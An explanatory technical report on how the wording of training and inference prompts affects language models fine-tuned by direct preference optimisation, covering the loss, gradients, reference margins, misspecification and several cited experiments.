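# How training prompts and inference prompts affect models trained with direct preference optimisation

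## What is direct preference optimisation, and where do prompts enter it?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and measures the change against a frozen copy of the model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores, while DPO needs neither step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models whose developers used DPO or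 a variant of it. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning tends to come out slightly ahead in comparisons, but developers have kept using DPO because it is cheaper and easier to run.

Someone has to choose how to word the prompt in each example. A dataset might present the question "Which planet has the shortest year: (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars or (D) Earth?" on its own, with a request to reason before answering, or after a general instruction to be a careful astronomy tutor. The right answer is always Mercury, but it is less clear whether models trained on the different versions would be equally accurate, or what happens when users word their own prompts differently again.

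### Language models, supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any sequence of tokens it outputs a probability for each possible next one. Write x for the prompt and y for an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The probability of the whole answer is then a product, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write in this form:

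π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The letter π stands for the model, which this literature calls the "policy", a word from reinforcement learning. The prompt x appears in every factor, so changing a few words of it can change the probability of every token in the same answer. In practice, researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

A pretrained language model tends to continue a prompt instead of answering it. In Lambert's example, it might follow a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to answer by raising the log-probability of good answers to a set of prompts. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to write answers rather than users' questions. Lambert notes that other post-training methods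 do the same. The prompt's wording still matters because the model conditions on it when predicting each token of the answer.

DPO trains on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Unlike SFT data, these pairs can mark an answer as bad. DPO also needs a reference model, which is a frozen copy used to measure how much the model changes in training. The reference is normally the model as it stood after SFT. Rafailov and colleagues had no such model for their dialogue experiments, so they made one by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the chosen answers alone.

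### The DPO loss

For a single preference pair, the quantity that training tries to make small is

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log[π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

and the full loss is its average over the dataset. Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. The model under training is π, and π_ref is the reference model. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The developer sets β, a positive constant that controls how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point: a larger β keeps it closer. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in one set of experiments.

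Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if less probable. The loss falls as the chosen answer's implicit reward increases relative to the rejected one's.

Suppose that the chosen answer to the planet question ends in (B) and the rejected one in (A), and that the reference model gives them log-probabilities of −20 and −18. Its reference margin, the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected one's, is then −2, so it favours the wrong answer. At the first step of training, π is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Some steps later, π gives the two answers log-probabilities of −19 and −22. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are now +0.1 and −0.4, the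 gap between them is 0.5, and the loss has dropped to about 0.47. All four log-probabilities depend on the wording of the prompt, so another wording would give different numbers, including a different reference margin.

The formula comes from the goal of RLHF, which is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution has moved from the reference model's. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that problem:

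π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so it is impractical to compute, but DPO doesn't need its value. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, puts the probability that a judge picks y_c over y_r at σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)). Z(x) is the same in both rewards, so the subtraction removes it, and the result gives the DPO loss.

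Z cancels only if both answers are conditioned on the same prompt x. Two differently worded prompts would give two different values of Z, which would stay in the formula. In its guide to DPO data, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, tells customers to use the same prompt for the chosen and the rejected answer. The derivation gives the reason for this, but it doesn't restrict what the shared prompt contains.

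### One question, four prompts

Someone writes a prompt at four points between the planet question and a model that answers it. The wordings below are invented but typical.

| Stage | Text around the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generating candidate answers | "Think step by step, then choose a letter." | Several answers, some ending in (B) and some in (A) |
| Comparing them | "Which of these two answers is more accurate and helpful?" | A chosen and a rejected answer |
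| Computing the loss | "Answer the following multiple-choice question." | A trained model |
| Using the model | "Reply with one letter only." | An answer for a user or a test |

The third of these is the training prompt and the fourth is the inference prompt.

The source of the answers in the first stage varies. In Rafailov and colleagues' outline, the reference model writes both answers to x. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) drew five answers to each question from the model they were about to train. Other developers use answers from other models. Lambert reports that for Olmo 3, an open model, the chosen answers came from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion.

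People, a reward model or a general language model acting as judge can compare the answers. Xiao and colleagues used a reward model, and kept the highest-scoring of the five answers as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. A language model judge needs its own prompt, which can be elaborate. The judge prompt for MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, includes instructions to ignore the answers' length and order and the assistants' names.

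Neither of these early prompts appears in the DPO loss. They affect training only through the answers they help produce and the labels those answers receive. A developer can therefore generate answers under one wrapper and compute the loss under another, and someone who downloads a public dataset may do so without knowing. The inference prompt is even further removed from training, since its author is often a user or tester who has never seen the training data.

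### The question and its wrapper

The word "prompt" covers both the question and the instruction wrapper, and a developer can vary the two separately. The wrapper is the fixed text around every question, such as a task instruction or a request for a certain format.

Researchers have done a fair amount of work on which questions to use in DPO. Xiao and colleagues, who use "prompt" and "question" interchangeably, ranked some 61,000 questions by the average reward of a model's answers and called the low-scoring ones hard. They then trained models by DPO on either the hardest quarter or an equal number of easier questions. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a baseline. After correction for answer length, a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters won 24.2% of comparisons when trained on the hard questions and 29.5%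 when trained on the easier ones. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a stronger model, the two figures were nearly equal, at 34.3% and 34.8%. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, selected questions by how much a model's preferences vary across pairs of answers. They report that DPO gave better results with the 10% of questions where preferences varied most than with the full dataset.

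These findings are about which questions to train on. They don't show what happens when a developer keeps every question and answer but rewrites the text around them, which is this report's subject.

The wrapper can include a system prompt, which is easy to overlook because nobody retypes it for each question. Chat models receive text in labelled roles, which Hugging Face's *Chat templates* lists as "user" for the person's messages, "assistant" for the model's and "system" for directives on how the model should act. The system prompt is the text in the system role. It usually comes first, and the user may never see it. Developers use it to supply the date, patch unwanted behaviour or set a persona, such as Lambert's example of a chatbot that talks like a pirate.

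A chat template is code that joins these messages into one sequence of tokens. It puts special markers around each message and, when the model is to reply, adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. Model families use different markers, and according to Hugging Face, using the wrong ones makes a model drastically worse. The markers are also fixed text around the question, so they count as part of the wrapper.

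Training software often applies a chat template automatically. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for an open-source training library, explains that the DPO trainer does this for data in conversational form. The training prompt is then the whole sequence the template produces, which can differ from the text in the data file. Two teams that start from the same file of questions but use different templates or default system prompts train on different prompts.

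### What "accuracy" means

Studies of DPO report at least three kinds of score, and a change of prompt can move them differently.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions with a known answer that the model gets right. With four options, guessing gives 25%. Testers can find the model's answer in two ways. Under exact match, the model writes a reply and software looks for the right letter in it. Under log-likelihood scoring, the tester checks whether the model gives the correct option a higher probability than the others, without having it write a reply. The tester can score either the option's letter or the full text of the answer, which is harder to predict. Lambert describes exact match as the standard for models after fine-tuning.

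Under exact-match scoring, a model's score depends partly on how the inference prompt asks for the answer. The test prompt that the Tülu 3 team used for MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, asks for brief reasoning and then a set closing phrase with the letter in brackets. A model that knows the answer but leaves out the phrase may score zero on that question. Lambert warns that formatting can take a score from 60% to nearly nothing, though the warning is about testing language models in general, doesn't mention DPO and isn't backed by an experiment. A drop in accuracy after a change of prompt may therefore reflect lost format as well as lost knowledge. Small differences also call for caution, because the Olmo 3 team found that most of its scores varied between repeated runs of an identical test, with standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 percentage points.

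A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. It suits tasks such as summarising, which have no answer key, but it also varies with the judge's prompt. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries from a DPO model with summaries from a model trained by reinforcement learning, using two different prompts. The DPO model won 47% of the time when they asked only which summary captured the important points better, and 54% when they also asked which was more concise. Human raters preferred the DPO model's summaries 58% of the time.

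The third measure is preference accuracy, which takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate answers. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defines it as how often the chosen answer's implicit reward is higher than the rejected answer's. Developers watch it during training and can also compute it on pairs held out from training. It is a poor guide to whether the model will answer correctly, because the implicit reward measures only change from the reference model, not where the model started.

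In the planet question, the reference model gave the chosen answer, which ends in (B), a log-probability of −20 and the rejected answer, which ends in (A), −18. Suppose that training lowers these to −21 and −20.5. Lambert reports that DPO commonly lowers both probabilities, the rejected answer's by more. Because the rejected answer has lost 2.5 and the chosen one only 1, preference accuracy counts the pair as a success, even though the model still gives the wrong answer the higher probability.

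## Why can the wording of the training prompt change what the model learns?

The training prompt affects every log-probability in the DPO loss, so its wording can change both the gradient, which determines each update to the model, and the minimum, where training would eventually lead. The loss contains no term for other wordings, so it does not directly specify how the model will respond to them.

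### The gradient

Write m_ref(x) for the reference margin, and m(x) for the policy margin, which is the same quantity in the model under training. In this notation, the DPO loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β[m(x) − m_ref(x)])

The difference in square brackets is the relative margin, or the model's progress since training began.

Each training step changes the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and the reference margin is a constant because the reference model is frozen. The chain rule therefore gives

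∇loss = −β · σ(−β[m(x) − m_ref(x)]) · ∇m(x)

where ∇m(x) = ∇log π(y_c | x) − ∇log π(y_r | x). Rafailov and colleagues derive the same expression. The middle factor is the pair's weight. It lies between 0 and 1, and it shrinks as the relative margin grows, so that training concentrates on pairs where the model has made little progress. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate.

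At the first step the model has not yet changed, so the relative margin is zero and every pair has weight σ(0) = 1/2, whatever the prompt wording. A pair that the reference model ranks badly wrong gets the same weight as one that it ranks correctly. If the weight is always 1/2, the first gradient should be exactly proportional to β. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) tested this in runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The measured gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% while β varied twentyfold.

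At the first step, then, wording can affect training only through ∇m(x), which has a direction and a length. Part of this effect comes through the token probabilities. Raising a token's log-probability pushes up the network's score for it in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so tokens the model already expects contribute almost nothing. But at the first token where the two answers differ, the push has its full size whatever the probabilities.

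Suppose the chosen answer to the planet question explains itself before giving (B), and the rejected answer is just "(A)". If the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, the model already assigns the explanation's tokens a high probability, so they add little to the gradient. If the prompt instead includes "Reply with one letter only", the same tokens are improbable, and much more of the gradient goes into raising their probability. The same pair could then teach the model to ignore a format instruction. This is an inference from the formula, which doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real network.

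### Premature satisfaction

After the first step, the weights begin to differ and the reference margin starts to matter. If β = 1 and the reference margin is −2, the reference model favours the wrong answer. If training then raises the policy margin to −0.5, the relative margin is 1.5 and the weight has dropped from 0.5 to σ(−1.5), or 0.18. But the policy margin is still negative, so the model gives the wrong answer about 1.6 times the probability of the right one. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*.

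If another wording of the same question gives a reference margin of +1, the same progress of 1.5 again gives a weight of 0.18, but the policy margin is now 2.5, so the model clearly favours the preferred answer. Because the weight depends only on progress, training slows equally in both cases, even though only one model favours the preferred answer.

Negative reference margins are common. Yuan and colleagues computed the margins for UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs, using three versions of Llama 3 8B as the reference model. Better-trained reference models produced fewer negative margins, but about 45% were negative even with the best one. The researchers' remedy, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces a negative reference margin with zero and leaves the rest of the loss unchanged. In two runs with identical settings, the model gave the chosen answer the higher probability on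 55.9% of evaluation pairs after DPO and on 60.4% after HyPO. But if a pair is mislabelled and the reference model gave the better answer the higher probability, HyPO pushes the model towards the worse answer more strongly than DPO does.

The reference model's probabilities depend on the prompt, so it is safe to infer that some pairs have a negative reference margin under one wording and a positive one under another. Yuan and colleagues did not test this, since they did not vary the wording of prompts.

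How much this matters depends on β and on the length of the answers. At β = 0.1, a more common value, the margins in the example give a weight of 0.46, which is hardly a reduction. The weight falls to 0.18 only at a relative margin of 15. For two single-letter answers, that would mean the odds had changed by a factor of about three million. Two long answers can reach that margin much more easily, because their log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens.

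### Preference variance

Guo and colleagues, who selected training questions by how much a model's preferences vary, based the method on a theorem about the size of the gradient. Their measure, preference variance, starts from pairs of answers that the model itself generates to a prompt. For each pair, the implicit rewards give a probability that the first answer beats the second. Preference variance, PVar(x), is the variance of that probability across pairs, and can range from 0 to 0.25. The theorem is

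‖∇loss(x)‖ ≤ 8β · L · γ · PVar(x)^(1/3)

where L is the maximum length of an answer in tokens and γ is a bound on how strongly the network's parameters affect its output scores. A prompt for which the model rates all its own answers about equally cannot produce a large gradient.

A wrapper that makes a model's answers more alike, such as a demand for one letter, might lower the preference variance, but the theorem doesn't quite show that this would weaken the training signal. Its proof averages over pairs in which the model draws both answers and nobody labels them. At the first step, every preference probability is 1/2, so the variance is zero and the bound implies a zero gradient. That is correct for unlabelled pairs, because their gradients cancel on average. But a labelled pair has weight 1/2 at that step, and its gradient, −(β/2)∇m(x), is generally not zero. The bound therefore doesn't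 limit what a model can learn from a labelled dataset.

The experiments also varied the questions, not the wrappers. Guo and colleagues estimated the variance for each question from five answers scored by a separate reward model. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on different halves of UltraFeedback and tested it on AlpacaEval 2. The length-corrected win rate was 36.2% with the highest-variance half, 34.9% with a random half and 34.8% with the lowest-variance half. With questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the figures were 36.2%, 33.6% and 32.9%, in the same order. The standard errors were typically between 1 and 2 points, so the UltraFeedback differences could be noise, but the Chatbot Arena differences are more persuasive.

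### An example with two possible answers

The gradient shows how training proceeds but not where it would end. For that, suppose that the planet question has only two possible answers, (B) and (A), and that judges who compare them pick (B), the correct one, 90% of the time. Let z stand for β times the relative margin of (B) over (A). The average loss is

−0.9 log σ(z) − 0.1 log σ(−z)

and its derivative is σ(z) − 0.9. The minimum is therefore at σ(z) = 0.9, where z = log 9. Undoing the logarithm gives

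final odds of (B) = reference odds of (B) × 9^(1/β)

The wording of the prompt enters only through the reference odds. Suppose that they are 1:1 under one wording and 1:3 under another.

| β | Factor 9^(1/β) | Final probability of (B), starting from 1:1 | Final probability of (B), starting from 1:3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.55 | 61% | 34% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 81 | 98.8% | 96.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.5 billion | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

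At β = 5, the highest value Rafailov and colleagues tried, the second wording leaves the wrong answer more likely than the right one even at the optimum. At β = 1, the probability of the right answer differs by 15 percentage points between the two wordings. At β = 0.1, their default, the difference is less than one part in a billion because both probabilities are very close to 1. The ratio between the two sets of odds is still 3, as at every other β.

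The formula is a special case of a theorem. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, prove that, for any number of answers, DPO's optimum gives each one a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · s(y)^(1/β)

Here s(y) is the answer's strength, a positive number that the Bradley–Terry model fits to the labels. In the example, the strengths are in the ratio 9:1. The researchers verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematics. They also trained Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral Nemo models by DPO on real sets of human rankings, and the resulting probabilities agreed closely with the formula. The theorem covers one prompt at a time and, by design, excludes generalisation from one text to another. Applying it to wording requires the further step of putting a different reference distribution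 into the formula for each version of the prompt.

For long answers, even a β of 0.1 may not remove the reference model's influence. At that β, labels that favour an answer 90% of the time add about 22 to its margin (log 9 divided by 0.1), but the reference margin can be larger. In one of Holliday and colleagues' examples, with full-length answers and Mistral Nemo's base model, the reference probabilities of two candidates were about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ and almost 1, a margin of −42. Labels favouring the weaker answer 90% of the time would raise its margin only to about −20, or odds of about two in a billion. A new prompt wording that moved such a reference margin by 20 or more could still decide which answer the trained model favours.

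Single letters and other short answers seldom start so far apart, so at the values of β that developers normally use, their optimum is practically the same under any reasonable wording. If experiments still show that wording changes a model's accuracy on such questions, the main cause must be training that stops short of the optimum, or the way the network generalises from the training prompts to the test.

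### Labels that never disagree, and training that stops early

The two-answer example and Holliday and colleagues' theorem both need judges who sometimes disagree. With two answers, this means that each must win at least one comparison. Many DPO datasets don't meet this requirement. When a developer keeps only the best and worst of several answers to a question, as Guo and colleagues did in most of their experiments, each question yields one pair with one label. The labels then favour the chosen answer 100% of the time, and no finite z satisfies σ(z) = 1, so the loss keeps falling for as long as the margin grows. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), one of several proposals to change this, shows that DPO drives the rejected answer's probability towards zero, and adds a penalty that gives the loss a finite optimum.

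With such data there is no final 90% or 75% to compare, so the result depends on when training stops. Suppose it stops when the relative margin has reached 1 under both wordings. (B) now has a probability of 73% under the wording that began at odds of 1:1, and 48% under the one that began at 1:3. The first model answers correctly and the second doesn't, although their relative margins are the same.

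A small β can make this more likely. In the two-answer example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the optimal relative margin from 2.2 to 22 and makes the first gradient ten times smaller. If the length of ∇m(x) stayed constant, plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate would need about a hundred times as many steps to reach the optimum.

Kruzhilov observed this in practice in training runs on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. At a fixed learning rate, lowering β from 0.01 to 0.002 raised the divergence per token from 0.54 to 0.83, consistent with the usual view that a smaller β lets a model move further from its reference. At still smaller values, the divergence fell again and the model hardly moved. These runs used plain stochastic gradient descent. AdamW, the optimiser that Guo and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues used, rescales each step and so hides part of the effect, though Kruzhilov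 found the same stalling with AdamW when β was very small.

A low β makes the optimum less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Whether the trained model becomes less sensitive also depends on the learning rate and the length of training, because a model that has changed little from the reference model keeps nearly all of the reference model's sensitivity.

### Scoring the reference model under a different prompt

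In ordinary DPO, the reference model and the model under training receive the same prompt. The loss doesn't strictly require this, because the two margins enter it separately. Suppose that a developer uses prompt x for the model under training and a differently worded prompt x′ for the reference model:

loss = −log σ(β[m(x) − m_ref(x′)])

Adding and subtracting m_ref(x) splits the expression in square brackets into two parts:

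m(x) − m_ref(x′) = [m(x) − m_ref(x)] + [m_ref(x) − m_ref(x′)]

The first part is the usual relative margin. The second is a constant for each pair and equals the difference the wording makes to the reference model.

One effect is that pairs no longer start with equal weights. A pair gets extra weight when its reference margin is higher under x′ than under x. For example, if the margin is −2 under x and +1 under x′, the constant is −3, and with β at 1 the pair's first weight is σ(3), or 0.95. If the developer swaps the two prompts, the first weight is 0.05. With β at 0.1, the two weights are 0.57 and 0.43.

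Scoring the reference model under a different prompt, x′, also changes the result of training, because the trained model's behaviour under x then builds on the reference model's behaviour under x′. In the two-answer example, the final odds under x are the reference odds under x′ multiplied by 9^(1/β). If a developer trains under the wording with reference odds of 1:3 but scores the reference model under the wording with odds of 1:1, the final probability at β = 1 is 90% instead of 75%.

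DPO's derivation still holds after this change because the chosen and rejected answers share the same x and the same x′, so the normalising term Z still cancels. The corresponding RLHF goal is to earn reward while staying close to the reference model's behaviour under x′. A developer could also create this mismatch between x and x′ by accident, for example by storing the reference model's log-probabilities and later editing the prompt template.

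This algebra doesn't show whether the change would be useful. The closest experiments change the reference model rather than its prompt. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes training a model with DPO or a related method, then retraining the starting model with the first result as its reference. The pairs are therefore weighted differently from the start of the second run. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a stronger reference model can improve DPO, but only if it is compatible with the model being trained. A reference model with a better prompt is closely related to the model being trained, which is a reason to expect compatibility but not evidence of it.

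### Prompts outside the training data

The DPO loss is a sum over the prompts in the dataset. Two models with the same margins on those prompts have the same loss, however much they differ on other prompts. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for answers. Shifting probability among answers that never occur in the data does not change whether a model minimises the loss. Their lemma covers only answers, but it extends directly to prompts because a prompt missing from the data adds no term to the loss.

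The theory behind DPO doesn't require a model to keep the same preferences when a prompt is reworded. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO can represent any reward function, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. That includes a reward function that favours the answer "Mercury" when a question comes with one instruction and "Venus" when the same question comes with another. Nothing in the DPO loss links the two prompts.

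If a model stored a separate list of probabilities for every prompt, training on one wording would leave all the others exactly as they were. Neural networks behave differently because all prompts share the same parameters. Suppose that training takes one small step of size η on a pair under prompt x, and that the pair has weight w. To a first approximation, the margin under another prompt x′ changes by

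η · β · w · ∇m(x) · ∇m(x′)

where the last two terms form a dot product. If x′ is the same as x, the dot product is the squared length of ∇m(x), so the margin rises. Under a different wording it rises if the two gradients point in similar directions, stays put if they are perpendicular, and falls if they oppose each other.

*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values* (2024) analyses this process in a simplified model, where training changes a single matrix of weights and a fixed vector represents each input. With the single-letter answers (B) and (A), the dot product of the gradients for two inputs is twice the dot product of their vectors. Suppose that the vectors for two wordings have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.5. Half of any gain under the first wording then carries over to the second. If the reference margins are −2 and −3, training that adds 4 to the first adds 2 to the second.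 The margins end at +2 and −1, so the model gives the right answer under the training prompt but still gives the wrong one under the other.

The paper's analysis bounds the error on new inputs in general. Treating a reworded prompt as a new input is an inference, and in a real network the vectors also change during training. Spill-over of this kind happens between answers. Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single preference pair and found that an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more probable, while the probabilities of unrelated answers hardly changed. When they took a step on many pairs at once, the probabilities of many chosen answers fell, which they attribute partly to interference between related answers.

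A wrapper that is identical in every training prompt affects the representation of every example, so a habit that all the chosen answers share, such as a certain length or format, could become tied to it. In the extreme case, called conditionalisation, the model would show the habit strongly when the wrapper is present and only weakly when it is absent. The formula allows this outcome, but it also allows the habit to transfer almost completely to other wordings, and only experiments can show which is more common.

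### Why DPO is misspecified for real networks

Shared parameters also prevent a network from fitting every preference independently. DPO's derivation assumes a model that can produce any set of answer probabilities for any prompt, which no real network can do. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) analyse the consequences in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. A statistical method is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the process that generated the data.

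Among the implicit rewards that the network can represent, DPO provably finds the closest match to the true rewards. Which match is closest depends on the data, because each comparison counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If the network can represent the true rewards exactly, changing these proportions doesn't affect the optimum. Otherwise it can, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

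Their example has three answers with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the second is the best. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At the start, θ = 0 and all three answers are equally likely. Increasing θ makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, the labels mostly favour the first, so DPO increases θ. With β at 2, θ settles near 0.5, the best answer's probability drops from 33% to 19%, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.88. If nearly all the comparisons are instead between the first and second answers, θ settles near −0.25, the best answer's probability rises to 42%, and the average reward rises to 1.09. Both cases use the same model and true rewards, and every label comes from those rewards.

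The example has no prompt, so its relevance to wording is an inference. The theorem covers many prompts, though, and counts comparisons separately for each one. A dataset with a single wrapper puts all its weight on that wording, so a network that cannot fit every comparison will fit that wording best. Changing the wrapper also changes which rewards the network can express through small adjustments, because those rewards depend on ∇log π(y | x). Wording could plausibly affect the optimum itself in both of these ways. The two-answer example seemed nearly to rule this out at small β, but its model could fit its labels perfectly.

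Gopalan and colleagues also propose a remedy called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the dataset, to absorb the part of the true reward that the network can't express. A penalty confines these numbers to directions that would not change RLHF's solution. The researchers prove that, for sufficiently large β, AuxDPO's optimum is approximately the same as RLHF's.

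In experiments comparing DPO with AuxDPO, Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question, before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered the scores in some subjects, including law (from 27.3% to 23.6%) and history (from 38.1% to 32.6%). When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, with separate questions for testing, the model scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

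These gains are consistent with the diagnosis but don't prove it, since the extra adjustable numbers might help for other reasons, and a model can score higher on a benchmark like this by learning to present its answers in the expected form. The proofs about DPO's failures and AuxDPO's optimum assume a large β, which keeps the model near its starting point, but developers usually set β to 0.1 or less. Gopalan and colleagues varied the training data and the method but not the wording of the prompts, so their results don't show how much of a real wording effect comes from misspecification.

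## How much does the wording of the training prompt change the result, and which wordings do better?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how the wording of the training prompt changes the result of DPO. Such a test would take one set of preference pairs, rewrite only the instruction around each question, train a model by DPO on each version and compare the results. Most research on DPO data concerns the questions or the answers. Xiao and colleagues, for example, ranked questions by difficulty. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and much less on that of the rejected ones.

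A few DPO experiments change the text around the question, but they also change something else. The most detailed evidence on wording comes from SFT.

### Changing the language of the prompt

The largest of these DPO experiments, *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), varied the language of the prompts. It translated 20,000 English prompts into six other languages and had EuroLLM-9B, an open multilingual model, write 64 answers to each prompt in each language. A reward model scored the answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and an answer that scored about two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one. *CROCO* pooled the answers across languages, so the two answers in a pair could be in different languages.

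They then made three versions of the dataset: one with each prompt in the chosen answer's language, one with it in the rejected answer's language, and one with it in any of the seven languages at random. After DPO with β at 0.1, they tested the models on EuroEval, a suite of reading, knowledge and reasoning tests. The last three columns show the change in points from before DPO.

| Test language (datasets) | Score before DPO | Prompt in chosen answer's language | Prompt in random language | Prompt in rejected answer's language |
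|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish (7) | 65.0 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| German (4) | 47.4 | +1.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| English (5) | 56.8 | +0.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Spanish (4) | 51.8 | +0.9 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| French (5) | 52.2 | +0.8 | −2.5 | −4.7 |
| Italian (3) | 54.3 | −1.3 | +3.6 | +7.3 |
| Dutch (4) | 68.0 | 0.0 | −2.6 | −2.8 |

Writing the prompt in the same language as the chosen answer gave the best score in every language except Italian, where it gave the worst. Averaged over the seven languages, scores rose by 0.4 points with these prompts and fell by 0.9 with prompts in the rejected answer's language. Without Italian, they rose by 0.7 and fell by 2.2.

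Zhang and colleagues conclude that the prompt should be in the chosen answer's language. They attribute the Italian result to the small number of Italian datasets and the high variance within them. But Italian has three datasets and German, Spanish and Dutch have only four each, so if a 7-point gain in Italian is noise, a 2-point loss in Spanish could be too. Averaging each score over three seeds doesn't settle this, because the score of the model before DPO is also an average over three, which suggests that the researchers repeated the tests and not the training.

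The results for single datasets are another reason for caution. More than half of the French loss comes from INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, where the score fell from 64.9 to 51.6. The Spanish score on INCLUDE fell by a similar amount, from 63.4 to 52.6, but it also fell to 53.1 in a separate run where the prompts and both answers were in Spanish, so a drop of that size can occur without a language mismatch. Similarly, the Italian score on MMLU rose by about nine points both with prompts in the rejected answer's language and in a run entirely in Italian.

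Changing a prompt's language alters it much more than paraphrasing does, and also changes what the pair teaches. If the prompt and rejected answer are in French but the chosen answer is in German, training rewards the model for replying in a language the user didn't use. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that a training prompt should suit the chosen answer, but it can't show how much rewording an instruction within one language would matter.

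### A role-play request and a planning prompt

A much smaller experiment did change the wording within one language. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, under the heading *why does off model sft degrade capabilities*, a commenter described using DPO to try to teach Qwen3-30B-A3B to talk like a pirate. The chosen answers came from a model told in its system prompt to talk like a pirate, and the rejected answers were ordinary. After training on these pairs, Qwen3-30B-A3B did not generally talk like a pirate. The commenter then added "Play the role of a fictional character in your response" to the user's prompt, both in training and in evaluation. This time the model answered like a pirate on about 60% of new prompts.

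But the commenter names a different model for the second result, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has nearly eight times as many parameters, so both the model and the prompt changed. The commenter thinks both changes helped, because a larger model better represents the difference between the two kinds of answer and the role-play request makes pirate speech less improbable before training starts. The commenter doesn't report how often the larger model talked like a pirate with the request alone or with DPO alone. The result is an anecdote, though it fits the earlier point that DPO builds on the reference model's odds. Another participant had also failed to teach the smaller model pirate speech. Lowering β produced some, but made the model's answers worse, including on mathematics.

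System prompts raise the same difficulty. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, used DPO to improve a customer-service agent built on Qwen3.5-9B. In use, the agent's system prompt included a planning guide for the order in which to call software tools. Tang's first version left this guide out of the training prompts, and the agent performed worse after DPO. The second version included the guide, and the average reward on the 375 tasks of tau2-bench, a test with simulated customers, was 0.338 without DPO and 0.355 with it.

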